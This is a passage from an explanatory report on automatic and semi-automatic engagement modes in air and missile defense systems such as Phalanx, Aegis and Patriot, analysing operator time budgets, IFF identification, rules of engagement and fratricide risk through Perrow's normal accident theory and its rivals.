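# Automatic Engagement Modes in Air and Missile Defense: Complexity, Coupling and the Operator's Role

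## How an air defense engagement works and what the operator does in each mode

Air and missile defense systems find aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and destroy them before they reach their targets. Computers now do much of this work. Many systems have an automatic mode, in which the system fires on any target that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, and many also have a semi-automatic mode, in which the system prepares the shot and waits for an operator's approval. At least 89 militaries use air defense systems with automated features, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute data cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Bode and Watts argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision as designers handed more tasks to machines. Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person watches an automatic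 process and steps in if it goes wrong. Whether an operator can do this well in air defense depends on how an engagement runs, how tightly its steps follow on each other (which the sociologist Charles Perrow called coupling), and how many seconds the operator has to think.

Much of the public evidence comes from three American systems. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that ships carry as a last defense against missiles. Its radar tracks both the target and the bullets and corrects the aim, so the system can complete an engagement by itself.

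Aegis is the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. It connects a large radar to the ship's displays, weapons and crew. Computers steer the radar's beam electronically.

Patriot is the Army's truck-mounted missile system for defending sites on land against aircraft and missiles. Units first received it in 1984. A battery has one radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits.

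Integrated air and missile defense joins sensors, command posts and launchers of several types in a network that shares tracks and assigns shots. The term entered US joint doctrine when the Pentagon revised the 2007 edition of *Joint Publication 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on countering air and missile threats.

### The engagement sequence

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing at it and assessing the result. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defense, divides it into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, firing, and assessment. The other services use different terms for much the same actions.

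Suppose a Patriot battery is guarding an airfield. Its radar picks up an echo, which shows only that something reflective is out there. The computer links successive echoes into a track, a numbered and labeled record of one object's position and motion over time. Tracks are inferences and can be wrong. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, gives two examples from airborne surveillance radar. Two aircraft flying close together may merge into one echo, and an aircraft that passes behind a mountain may reappear as a new track with no history.

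The next step is classification, which means deciding what kind of object the track is, mainly from its speed, height and flight path. Identification means deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The Army's manual treats classification as a part of identification, but the two can fail separately. A crew may know that a track is a fighter but not know whose it is. A computer may also misclassify a friendly fighter as a missile, and then nobody may think to ask whose it is.

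The computer then estimates where and when the object will arrive and pairs it with a launcher. The crew also needs a method of fire. In shoot-look-shoot, the battery fires once, checks the result, and fires again if the target survived. In a salvo, it fires two missiles almost together because there is no time to check the first shot. In ripple fire, it fires two or more missiles at set intervals.

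After launch, Patriot's radar supports the missile in flight, and the operator can still abort the engagement. The U.S. Army has two orders for stopping fire. "Hold fire" stops further shots and, where the equipment allows, prevents missiles already in flight from hitting their targets. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles in flight continue. Afterwards, the crew assesses the result and fires again if necessary.

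The Office of Technology Assessment argued that correct information at any one of these steps can break a chain of errors that would otherwise end in fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. It also found that very few fratricides came from mechanical malfunction alone, and that nearly all followed from deliberate but mistaken human decisions. That finding is based on wars in which people did nearly all the aiming and firing, so it is weak evidence of how often an automatic mode would go wrong.

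### Identification friend or foe

The standard tool for identification is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator located with the radar sends a coded radio signal along the radar beam at 1,030 megahertz. A friendly aircraft's transponder replies in all directions at 1,090 megahertz, and the operator's screen shows the reply beside the radar echo.

Interrogations are sent in several modes. In the older modes, an interrogation is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them identifies the mode: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2, 8 for Mode 3 and 21 for Mode C, which requests altitude. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Mode 3 is identical to the civil Mode A used by airliners, and its reply carries one of 4,096 codes. None of these modes is encrypted, so a Mode 3 reply shows that an aircraft has a working transponder but gives little indication of whose side it is on.

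Mode 4 added encryption. The question carries up to 32 coded pulses, and a transponder ignores any question that lacks the right code. Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, is a military-only mode with stronger encryption, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. Mode 4 crews changed the code once a day, while Mode 5 changes it every few seconds, and the Pentagon ordered its forces to convert to Mode 5 by June 2020, Asia Times reported.

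A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The aircraft may be neutral and carry no military transponder, or it may be a friend with broken equipment, an outdated code or a transponder that the pilot has switched off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they turned theirs off on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a stray interrogation signal would trigger a reply and reveal the aircraft. Enemy jamming can also block the exchange.

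The chance that a silent track is hostile also depends on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are flying. Suppose there are 200 friendly aircraft and two enemy ones, and 2 percent of friendly transponders fail to answer. Six aircraft are then silent, and four of them are friendly. The side that dominates the air therefore has the least reason to shoot at a silent track.

### Rules of engagement and self-defense

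Because identification is often incomplete, commanders decide in advance what crews may do with an uncertain track. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when forces may open fire. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), the current US standing rules took effect on 13 June 2005 and cover both self-defense and the use of force to accomplish a mission. For air defense, the U.S. Army describes three settings. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defense or when ordered by a higher command. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, they may fire only on targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

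The change from tight to free reverses how operators treat unknown aircraft, and therefore what a missing IFF reply means. The Army's manual even lists the lack of a proper friendly code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile. For the reasons above, a missing code is weak evidence, but the rule can still make sense because the relative harm of firing on a friend and letting an attacker through varies from place to place. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted an aircraft carrier with a broad land area. One attacker that gets through can cripple the carrier, so in wartime its defenders treated an approaching aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise. Over a wide area with several layers of defense, the next layer can catch an intruder that the first let pass, so defenders there assumed that an unknown aircraft might be a friend.

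Self-defense overrides all three settings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules give every unit commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A battery that may not fire at an unknown aircraft may therefore fire at a missile coming straight for it, and if the computer labels the aircraft as such a missile, the crew gains an authority to fire that it would otherwise lack. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, reports that this authority was the legal basis for the shot that destroyed a British Tornado in 2003.

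### Three kinds of target

A ballistic missile burns its rocket early in flight and then coasts along an arc that a computer can predict. Aircraft do not fly that way, so the U.S. Army generally treats ballistic missiles as hostile and advises basing the rules for them on trajectory. Identification is therefore nearly complete once the system has classified the track as a ballistic missile. The missile appears small on radar and moves very fast as it nears its target, and defenders get little warning.

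An anti-radiation missile homes on radar emissions, so it threatens the battery itself. An aircraft usually launches it from beyond the battery's range. The crew, who are themselves under attack, have little time to decide whether to shoot at the missile or stop transmitting. If they stop transmitting, the battery can no longer track targets with its own radar.

Aircraft are the hardest to judge because they turn, climb and fly alongside other aircraft, and some carry passengers. Both sides may also fly the same type. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the same type of French-made aircraft as France, which belonged to the coalition against it. Cruise missiles add to the difficulty because they have wings and air-breathing engines, as aircraft do, and can approach from any direction at altitudes below 50 meters.

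### What happens if the operator does nothing

The clearest way to tell the operating modes apart is to imagine an operator who never touches the controls.

- In manual mode nothing happens. The operator has to pick the target, assign the weapon and fire.
- In semi-automatic mode the system recommends and prepares a shot, then waits. If no approval comes, it does not fire, and a real attacker gets through.
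- In automatic mode the system fires.

A distracted or confused operator therefore lets an enemy pass in semi-automatic mode but lets a mistaken shot go ahead in automatic mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at MIT (Bertuccelli, 2004), calls the semi-automatic arrangement management by consent and the automatic one management by exception. An operator in automatic mode has tools besides the abort. On Patriot, an "engage hold" order exempts a chosen track from automatic fire, but the operator has to doubt that track in time to give the order.

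Army doctrine also has "modes of control", which determine who may authorize a shot. They are separate from the engagement mode, which determines what the computer does while those people decide. Under centralized control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission before each shot. Under decentralized control, the headquarters watches and intervenes by exception. In "autonomous operations", the battery has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander must decide alone.

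### The time budget

The case for automatic mode is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Radar cannot see far past the horizon, and a missile skimming the sea stays below the horizon for most of its flight. The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as if its radius were a third larger, about 8,500 km. An antenna at height *h* then sees the surface out to the square root of 2 × 8,500,000 × *h* meters, or about 4.12√*h* kilometers with *h* in meters. Adding the same term for the target gives

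distance in km ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂).

For a radar on a 20-meter mast and a missile flying at 5 meters, the radar horizon is 27.6 km. A missile traveling at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes 31 seconds.

The crew gets only part of that time. This illustration assumes that the crew aims to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, that the interceptor averages 600 meters per second, and that tracking, classification and launch take ten seconds in total. These are round numbers, not the specifications of any system.

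| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| From horizon to the 5 km line | 75 s | 25 s |
| After subtracting interceptor flight (8 s) | 67 s | 17 s |
| After subtracting tracking and launch (10 s) | 57 s | 7 s |

The last row shows the time left for a human decision. Against the slower missile, it is nearly a minute, or about 30 seconds if the crew allows another ten seconds to assess the first shot and fire a second. Against the faster missile, these assumptions leave no time to assess the first shot and fire again, and if tracking and launch took 17 seconds instead of ten, no decision time would remain. The times are also optimistic because the table assumes that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, and waves and a small radar echo can delay detection.

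A higher radar gives defenders more time to respond. A radar in an aircraft at 8,000 meters could in principle detect the same missile at about 378 km, which is one reason to use networks that pass tracks from distant sensors to a ship or battery.

For ballistic missiles, the short flight limits the time available more than the horizon does. Bertuccelli gave rough step times for Patriot: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load the missile's data. These add up to 50 to 100 seconds before launch. The same slides put the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes, so a slow crew could use more than half of the shortest flight before firing. Several missiles may also arrive at once. Hawley, a critic of automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are "too complex and time-limited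 for direct, in-the-loop human participation".

There is some evidence that crews identify aircraft less accurately when rushed. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that in air defense training, crews of the shortest-range weapons made identification errors most often. A gun crew cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, and by then the choice feels like "us or them". These crews may also have had poorer sensors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

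Aircraft usually give the crew more time. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second is nearly seven minutes away when the radar detects it at 100 km. Hawley's early studies for the Army supported the view that automatic mode did not suit conventional air threats, and when Patriot entered service the Army instructed crews not to use it. Crews first used the mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. A crew that reserves automatic mode for missiles and takes more time over aircraft relies on the system to classify each track correctly.

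## Perrow's chart and how to place an air defense system on it

When a computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the error may be caught because an IFF reply contradicts the label or the operator notices that the "missile" is turning. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), Perrow proposed a general theory of why errors like this are contained in some technologies and lead to disasters in others. He argued that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual engineering remedy, can fail because each safeguard makes the system more complex and may create a new kind of accident.

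### Interactions and coupling

The horizontal axis of Perrow's chart runs from linear to complex interactions. In a linear system, parts affect each other in expected, visible sequences. If one machine on an assembly line stops, the machines after it run out of work, and everyone can see why. In a complex system, parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. For example, in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in the first stage may show up in the second.

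The vertical axis runs from loose to tight coupling. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can correct it.

A system can be high on one axis and low on the other. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives a dam as an example of a linear, tightly coupled system. Engineers can easily understand why a dam failed, but nobody can contain the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts interact in surprising ways, yet staff can delay or retract a bad decision and find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, a combination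 that Perrow thought made some accidents unavoidable.

In what Perrow called a normal accident, or system accident, two or more failures, perhaps all small, interact in a way that no designer foresaw, and the damage spreads before the operators understand it. "Normal" means that the accident is built into the system, though it may be rare. Most accidents are simpler. One or two parts fail in a foreseeable way, and engineers can look for such failures by checking parts one at a time. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian review of accident theories, points out that combinations are much harder to check. A system with 100 parts has 100 possible single failures, but 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and more than 3.9 million sets of four.

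Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds, according to Scharre (2016) in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Perrow thought they could easily have handled any of the failures separately.

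### Questions to ask of an air defense system

Perrow named weapon systems in general among the complex, tightly coupled technologies, but his chart has no separate place for air defense. His entry does list the signs of each condition, and most of them convert readily into questions about a particular battery or ship. Four concern complexity:

- Does one part do several jobs, so that a single fault affects them all? Perrow called this a common-mode connection. A Patriot battery's one radar finds targets, tracks them and supports the missile in flight.
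- Are there feedback loops? Phalanx has one by design, since it tracks its own bullets and corrects its aim. An unplanned loop would arise if a battery reported a mistaken track to other units and later took the same track, coming back to it, as confirmation.
- Is the crew's information indirect? Operators usually see a symbol and a label, and seldom the aircraft itself.
- How well does the crew understand the system? They may not be able to predict which flight paths the computer will mistake for a missile's, or what will happen when they change a setting.

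Four more concern coupling:

- How long can the crew wait before they lose the chance to intercept?
- Can they change the order of the steps, for example by going back to identification after the computer has assigned a launcher?
- If they hold this shot, can another weapon or another layer of defense still deal with the target?
- Is there slack in missiles, sensors and people?

How tightly coupled an air defense system is depends partly on the target. With the same equipment, a crew may have seconds to decide about a fast missile and minutes to decide about an aircraft, a difference that a single dot on the chart would not show. Conditions can also change a system's place on the chart. SINTEF recounts the organizational psychologist Karl Weick's argument about Tenerife airport, where two jumbo jets collided in 1977. Weick argued that crowding, poor visibility and very large aircraft on a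 narrow runway made the airport more complex and more tightly coupled than on an ordinary day, and that errors in radio communication then made it worse.

An air defense system's position on the chart also shifts with the type of engagement. An engagement against a ballistic missile is tightly coupled but fairly linear, while one against an aircraft is usually more complex and more loosely coupled. Misclassifying an aircraft as a ballistic missile can produce the worst combination, high complexity with tight coupling, because an ambiguous target must then be handled in the short time a missile allows.

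The answers also depend on where the analyst draws the edge of "the system". A gun with its own radar, taken alone, is tightly coupled but fairly linear, since it detects, tracks, fires and corrects in a fixed order. Judged this way, a weapon that destroys a friendly aircraft may not have malfunctioned, because it hit what the computer aimed it at. Including the crew, with its displays, training and orders, adds complexity but may loosen the coupling, because people can stop the sequence. The whole defended airspace also contains pilots, transponders, headquarters and neighboring batteries, so far more interactions are possible. Many of the links are loose, however, since a pilot can turn back and one mistaken shot does not automatically set off another. Perrow's chart gives aircraft and airways separate places, and *Accidents, Normal* allows that a tightly coupled system may be only loosely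 coupled to its neighbors. UNIDIR warns that a weapon may instead sit inside a larger system that is itself complex and tightly coupled. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation case, treats the interface between two parts as a part in its own right, which would put the operator's display and the IFF link inside the boundary. A study of fratricide has to include at least the weapon, the crew and the friendly aircraft in the system.

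### Central control or local discretion

Perrow thought that systems in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart need both central control and local discretion, which an organization can hardly provide at once. Tight coupling requires a fast, coordinated response, which has to be directed from the top because only the people there see the whole system. But when complexity produces several small, odd failures, only the people close to them can make sense of them. Perrow found that risky systems tended to err toward centralization, which designers and managers prefer.

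In air defense, a headquarters may know the flight plans and can keep two batteries from firing at the same target, while the crew of one battery may know that its radar has been producing false tracks all morning. Exchanging messages to get permission for every shot takes seconds, but a crew that decides alone may fire at an aircraft that headquarters could have identified.

In Perrow's terms, automatic mode is closer to central control than to local control, even though the battery fires by itself. It carries out decisions that designers and commanders made earlier and elsewhere, and SINTEF counts the programming and drilling of emergency responses among the means of centralizing. An operator's veto gives some discretion back to the people on the spot, so the semi-automatic mode can be seen as an attempt to combine central and local control.

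Perrow preferred to redesign the system. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled when authorities introduced separation rules and narrow routes, which gave controllers more room to correct a mistake. Commanders can similarly route friendly aircraft away from batteries. Where redesign was impossible and the potential harm was catastrophic, Perrow favored abandoning the technology. That advice is harder to apply to air defense than to nuclear power, which has substitutes, because a ship that switches off its defenses is exposed to missiles. Perrow did recommend weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and for air defense that comparison would include the attacks that would get through.

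### The operator as a circuit breaker

Scharre argues that a person who must approve each shot acts as a buffer and so loosens the coupling. He bases this on "damage potential", the harm a system can do between when it starts to fail and when someone corrects it. That harm depends on the weapon's power, how fast it engages, how much ammunition it has and how long the correction takes.

Suppose a software fault makes a battery treat friendly aircraft as missiles. One such aircraft comes into range every 20 seconds, and the operator needs a minute to understand the problem and stop the system. In automatic mode, the battery could fire at three or four aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve each shot, and can refuse the next one if they learn that a friendly aircraft has been shot down.

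Scharre compares this with circuit breakers in financial markets. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes, and automated trading at least worsened the fall. Regulators responded with measures including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. An operator who approves each engagement likewise separates it from the next. Scharre adds that a flaw in a program is present in every copy, while thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

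His model is C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its computer marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator still has to confirm every target. The computer tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator is there to handle situations the programmers did not expect.

This claim is limited, since Scharre accepts that operators may not discover a failure until after it has happened. Such a breaker can stop a run of wrong shots without preventing the first, and in air defense a single missile can kill everyone aboard an airliner. Catching the first error and stopping its repetition are different tasks, so success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

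The comparison with markets is also imperfect. A market circuit breaker trips automatically when prices fall by a set amount, and it halts trading for everyone. An air defense operator has to notice the error first, often on a display produced by the same system that made it. As Scharre himself observes, war has no referee who can call a time-out, so the enemy keeps attacking in the meantime.

The operator can work as a buffer only if at least three conditions hold. One is having enough time to intervene. Scharre says that letting an inattentive driver take the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic offers "merely the illusion of control". An air defense operator with only a few seconds to judge a fast missile is in much the same position.

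The operator also needs information that does not come from the part that has failed. Suppose that the computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100, that IFF fails to correct the label one time in 50, and that the operator approves one wrong shot in ten. If these failures are independent, the battery fires on one friendly aircraft in 50,000. But if the operator simply accepts the label and the missing IFF reply on the screen, the human check adds nothing, and the battery fires on one in 5,000. A flight schedule, a radio call or a second radar could restore some of the lost protection.

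Finally, the operator must be willing to refuse. Scharre calls for training that makes operators exercise judgment and a culture that holds them responsible. Otherwise, he warns, automation bias (accepting the machine's output without the checks the situation calls for) leaves a human in the loop "in name only". Approval can also look like the cautious choice, because an operator who refuses to fire at a real missile may die along with the rest of the unit.

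Scharre's best example of a successful human check comes from nuclear warning. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report an attack but reported a malfunction instead, reasoning that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. Petrov had minutes to decide, knowledge that did not depend on the satellites, and the nerve to depart from doctrine. An air defense crew rarely has such a clue, because an attack by a single aircraft or missile is plausible.

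Even a direct look at a target may not be enough to identify it correctly. *Accidents, Normal* describes Scott Snook's study of two US fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters. The weather was clear, and the helicopters were following an announced flight plan. The fighter pilots had time to fly past and inspect the helicopters but still misidentified them. Snook traced the error to many small mistakes and mismatches between organizations.

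UNIDIR doubts that teams of people and machines can prevent accidents on their own. It cites aerospace research in which greater machine autonomy sometimes increased users' workload and made it hard for them to understand what the system was doing. An approval step also adds displays, alarms and procedures, any of which can confuse the operator. The operator may therefore loosen the coupling while adding complexity. Whether the looser coupling outweighs the added complexity, and by how much, depends partly on what experiments on operators show.

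### Two rival theories

Some researchers rejected Perrow's pessimism after studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which seemed to manage dangerous technology very well. According to SINTEF, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini found that an aircraft carrier typically completed more than 10,000 arrested landings in a six-month deployment without an accident. Aircraft touched each other in about one of every 7,000 moves on deck.

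Their explanation starts with crew members who know each other's jobs, watch each other work and speak up about mistakes. At busy moments, authority passes from the highest-ranking person to whoever knows most. Weick argued that a shared culture can produce the order that would otherwise require central control, which would resolve Perrow's dilemma. If the theory is right, air defense crews with the same equipment will differ in their error rates according to their training, their openness about near misses and how readily they defer to expertise.

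The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is some evidence that organizations can reduce accidents. Scharre reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the program began in 1963, the Navy lost one, which the program had not certified. He doubts that other services and countries could maintain the same standard for autonomous weapons.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that the organizations in these studies were not tightly coupled or complex in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and the carriers were operating in peacetime, when they could delay or divert aircraft. The paper also notes that even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing but may not order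 one to go ahead. This matters for air defense because a veto works best when doing nothing is safe, and holding fire is safe only if the target is harmless.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of the three critics, has developed a different theory, which treats safety as a problem of control. It starts with safety constraints, which are limits that behavior must stay within. For example, Dulac and colleagues write that in wartime, pilots must always be able to identify the nationality of aircraft and troops around them. Many people and machines help enforce such a constraint, from the designers to the crew. Each acts on a model of the situation and needs feedback to keep that model correct. An accident happens when the controls, taken together, fail to enforce the constraint.

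This can happen even when every part works as designed. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs, the movement produced a false signal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. An air defense computer could similarly apply its classification rules correctly to an aircraft that its designers did not anticipate.

Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, but they think Perrow gave up too soon because he considered only one remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system or install interlocks that physically or electronically block a dangerous action. They don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a shipbuilder can supply lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. In air defense, an interlock might block automatic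 fire in a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, though an attacker could then use the corridor to avoid automatic fire.

The theories lead to different expectations about a mistaken shot and about the operator:

| Theory | Expected cause | Value of operator approval | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Small failures combine unexpectedly and too fast to correct | Loosens coupling if there is time, but may add complexity | Complex, tightly coupled systems have no more such accidents than simpler ones with similar use |
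| High-reliability theory | Weak training, silence about errors, rigid deference to rank | Depends on the crew's skill and culture | Excellent crews make the same errors as poor ones |
| Leveson's control theory | Missing controls or feedback leave a safety constraint unenforced | Depends on feedback that can correct the operator's picture | Accidents continue at the same rate after designers supply the missing controls |

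A further account, Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), blames the way armed forces acquire software in the years before a weapon enters service. The explanations can overlap. Perrow might see a confusing display as a source of complexity, a high-reliability theorist might see it as a training problem, and Leveson might see it as missing feedback, so finding such a display in an accident report does not settle which theory is right.

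### Are the axes too vague to test?

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, that the theory covers very few accidents and that it is of little use for policy. Perrow's own examples support the claim that few accidents fit the theory. He concluded that Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Challenger explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

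Perrow's definitions are vague, which makes it easy to place a system on the chart after an accident. SINTEF describes a blowout on Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform. The staff who planned the well work had not considered it particularly complex or dangerous, and the complex interactions became obvious only after the gas escaped. This may mean that the planners misjudged the system, or that any system looks complex once it has surprised someone. SINTEF also applied Perrow's questions to the Åsta railway accident and could not reach a firm conclusion. A single error had been enough to cause a catastrophe, which suggested an ordinary component failure, but poor communications had also left train crews to act alone in a tightly coupled system.

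A related complaint is that no safety record could refute the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a system may still have a normal accident however long it has run without one. Scharre's version is open to this objection. He writes that rare accidents become "normal" because enough exposure makes them effectively inevitable, and he applies this to the Patriot fratricides of 2003. If each exposure carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one accident in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of one in 100,000, that is 63 percent after 100,000 exposures and over 99 percent after 500,000. The same formula applies to a simple valve, so to support Perrow's distinctive claim, an investigator has to show that the accident came from an interaction nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

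Defenders have tried to make the theory measurable. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, concedes that its definitions are imprecise and recasts them in engineering terms. Frederick Wolf, in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), noted that very few people had tested the theory since 1984. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, then studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and its reliability. Resources are a form of slack, so this fits what Perrow said about coupling.

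These results rebut the criticism that nothing in the theory can be measured, but they are much weaker evidence that the theory is right about air defense. A refinery with more resources may also have better managers and newer equipment, and a correlation cannot separate their effects from that of looser coupling. Refinery operators also have no enemy trying to deceive them.

A fair test of the chart on air defense would fix the system's boundary, the engagement mode and the type of target before looking at the outcome. The analyst would answer the questions about complexity and coupling from manuals and design documents, without using the accident report. The test would also need to include systems with the same features that had no accident. Perrow complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking how many other plants had those conditions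 and ran safely. His own chart is open to the same criticism, and comparison cases are hard to find for air defense because uneventful days at a missile battery are seldom reported publicly.

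## What automatic modes do in Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all fire without an operator's approval, but different people set the rules for firing. Engineers built Phalanx's threat test into the gun. Aegis crews enter their own rules for each deployment. Patriot crews choose among a few modes whose rules engineers wrote years earlier. Who wrote the rules affects how well a crew can predict what the system will do next and when a person can stop it.

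Fact files, training manuals and designers' accounts explain fairly well what the controls do, but they leave out most of the numbers. The speed and range thresholds for treating a track as a target are not public, and neither are the current software settings.

### Phalanx

A Phalanx mount carries everything it needs to find and shoot at a target. The *PHALANX Close In Weapon System CIWS Product Brochure* (General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, 2024) lists a search radar and a tracking radar in addition to the gun. The search radar uses moving-target indication, a filter that removes echoes from stationary objects. The tracking radar measures a target's speed from the change in frequency of its echo.

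In automatic mode, Phalanx follows a fixed sequence. The search radar scans the surroundings, and the computer compares each moving object with its threat criteria. If an object meets them, the tracking radar locks on and the gun fires once the object is within range. The computer then assesses whether the rounds have destroyed the target and stops the gun. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older official fact sheet, notes that separate systems usually perform these functions.

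The Navy does not publish Phalanx's threat criteria. They presumably describe something fast heading for the ship, since the gun is meant to stop such threats. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) does not mention an IFF interrogator, so the test may depend on motion alone. That would fit what Glenn Brindel, captain of the frigate Stark, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* (1987). He normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

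The Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, and its magazine holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of firing before the crew has to reload. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the gun's range as 5 kilometers down to 300 meters. A missile flying at 300 meters per second crosses that zone in about 16 seconds, and one at 900 meters per second in about five.

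Phalanx's most unusual feature is that it corrects its aim while firing. It tracks its own rounds along with the target and shifts the barrels to close the gap between them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An ordinary gun computer predicts where the shell and the target will meet but doesn't measure how far the shell missed. At a range of 1,500 meters, an aiming error of a tenth of a degree puts the rounds 2.6 meters off, enough to miss a missile. A round that leaves the muzzle at 1.1 kilometers per second takes at least 1.4 seconds to get that far, so the first useful correction comes more than a second into the burst. The gun also scatters its rounds on purpose to allow for the remaining pointing error, according to the National Research Council.

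This feedback improves the aim but does not affect which target the system chooses. If a friendly helicopter met the threat criteria, the feedback would make the system more likely to hit it.

Phalanx has a local and a remote control panel and two anti-air modes, automatic and manual, according to the Navy training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*. The manual mode is really semi-automatic, because Phalanx still identifies the threat by itself and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator then fires the gun.

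The crew's main decision before an engagement is which mode to use. During an engagement, the operator can use a manual override to break off from a target, but an operator who takes two seconds to react will do so after the gun has already fired about 150 rounds. If the operator does nothing, the system completes the engagement in automatic mode but does not fire in manual mode.

The latest version, Block 1B, first went to sea in 1999. It has an electro-optical sensor, which gives the crew a picture as well as a radar echo, and it can fire at small boats, helicopters and drones. The Navy keeps a person in the decision to fire at small boats. Boats are harder than missiles to tell apart from harmless traffic, so the picture helps the operator identify them, and because they are slower, the operator has more time to decide.

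Phalanx has also become less isolated. The National Research Council describes the original as completely autonomous and later mounts as tied into other combat systems, including those on some Aegis ships. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Naval Sea Systems Command article, reports that engineers are working to make Phalanx upgrades coordinate with Aegis, and that the Aegis program director at one of the Navy's warfare centers values Phalanx as an independent defense. It is hard to get the full benefit of both coordination and independence. A separate gun still works when the ship's main radar fails and is unaffected by mistakes in Aegis, while a connection can give the gun earlier warning but may also give it a wrong track. How much control the connection gives Aegis over the gun is not public.

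### Aegis

Aegis must handle many targets at once, at much longer range. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, divides Navy combat systems into components that detect targets, components that identify them and decide whether to engage, and components that schedule and carry out the engagement. In Aegis, the main radar can search, track targets and guide missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets. A computer called Command and Decision handles identification and the decision to engage. A separate weapons control system then assigns and launches the missiles. For some missiles, smaller radars must also illuminate the target at the end of the flight so the missile can home on the reflection.

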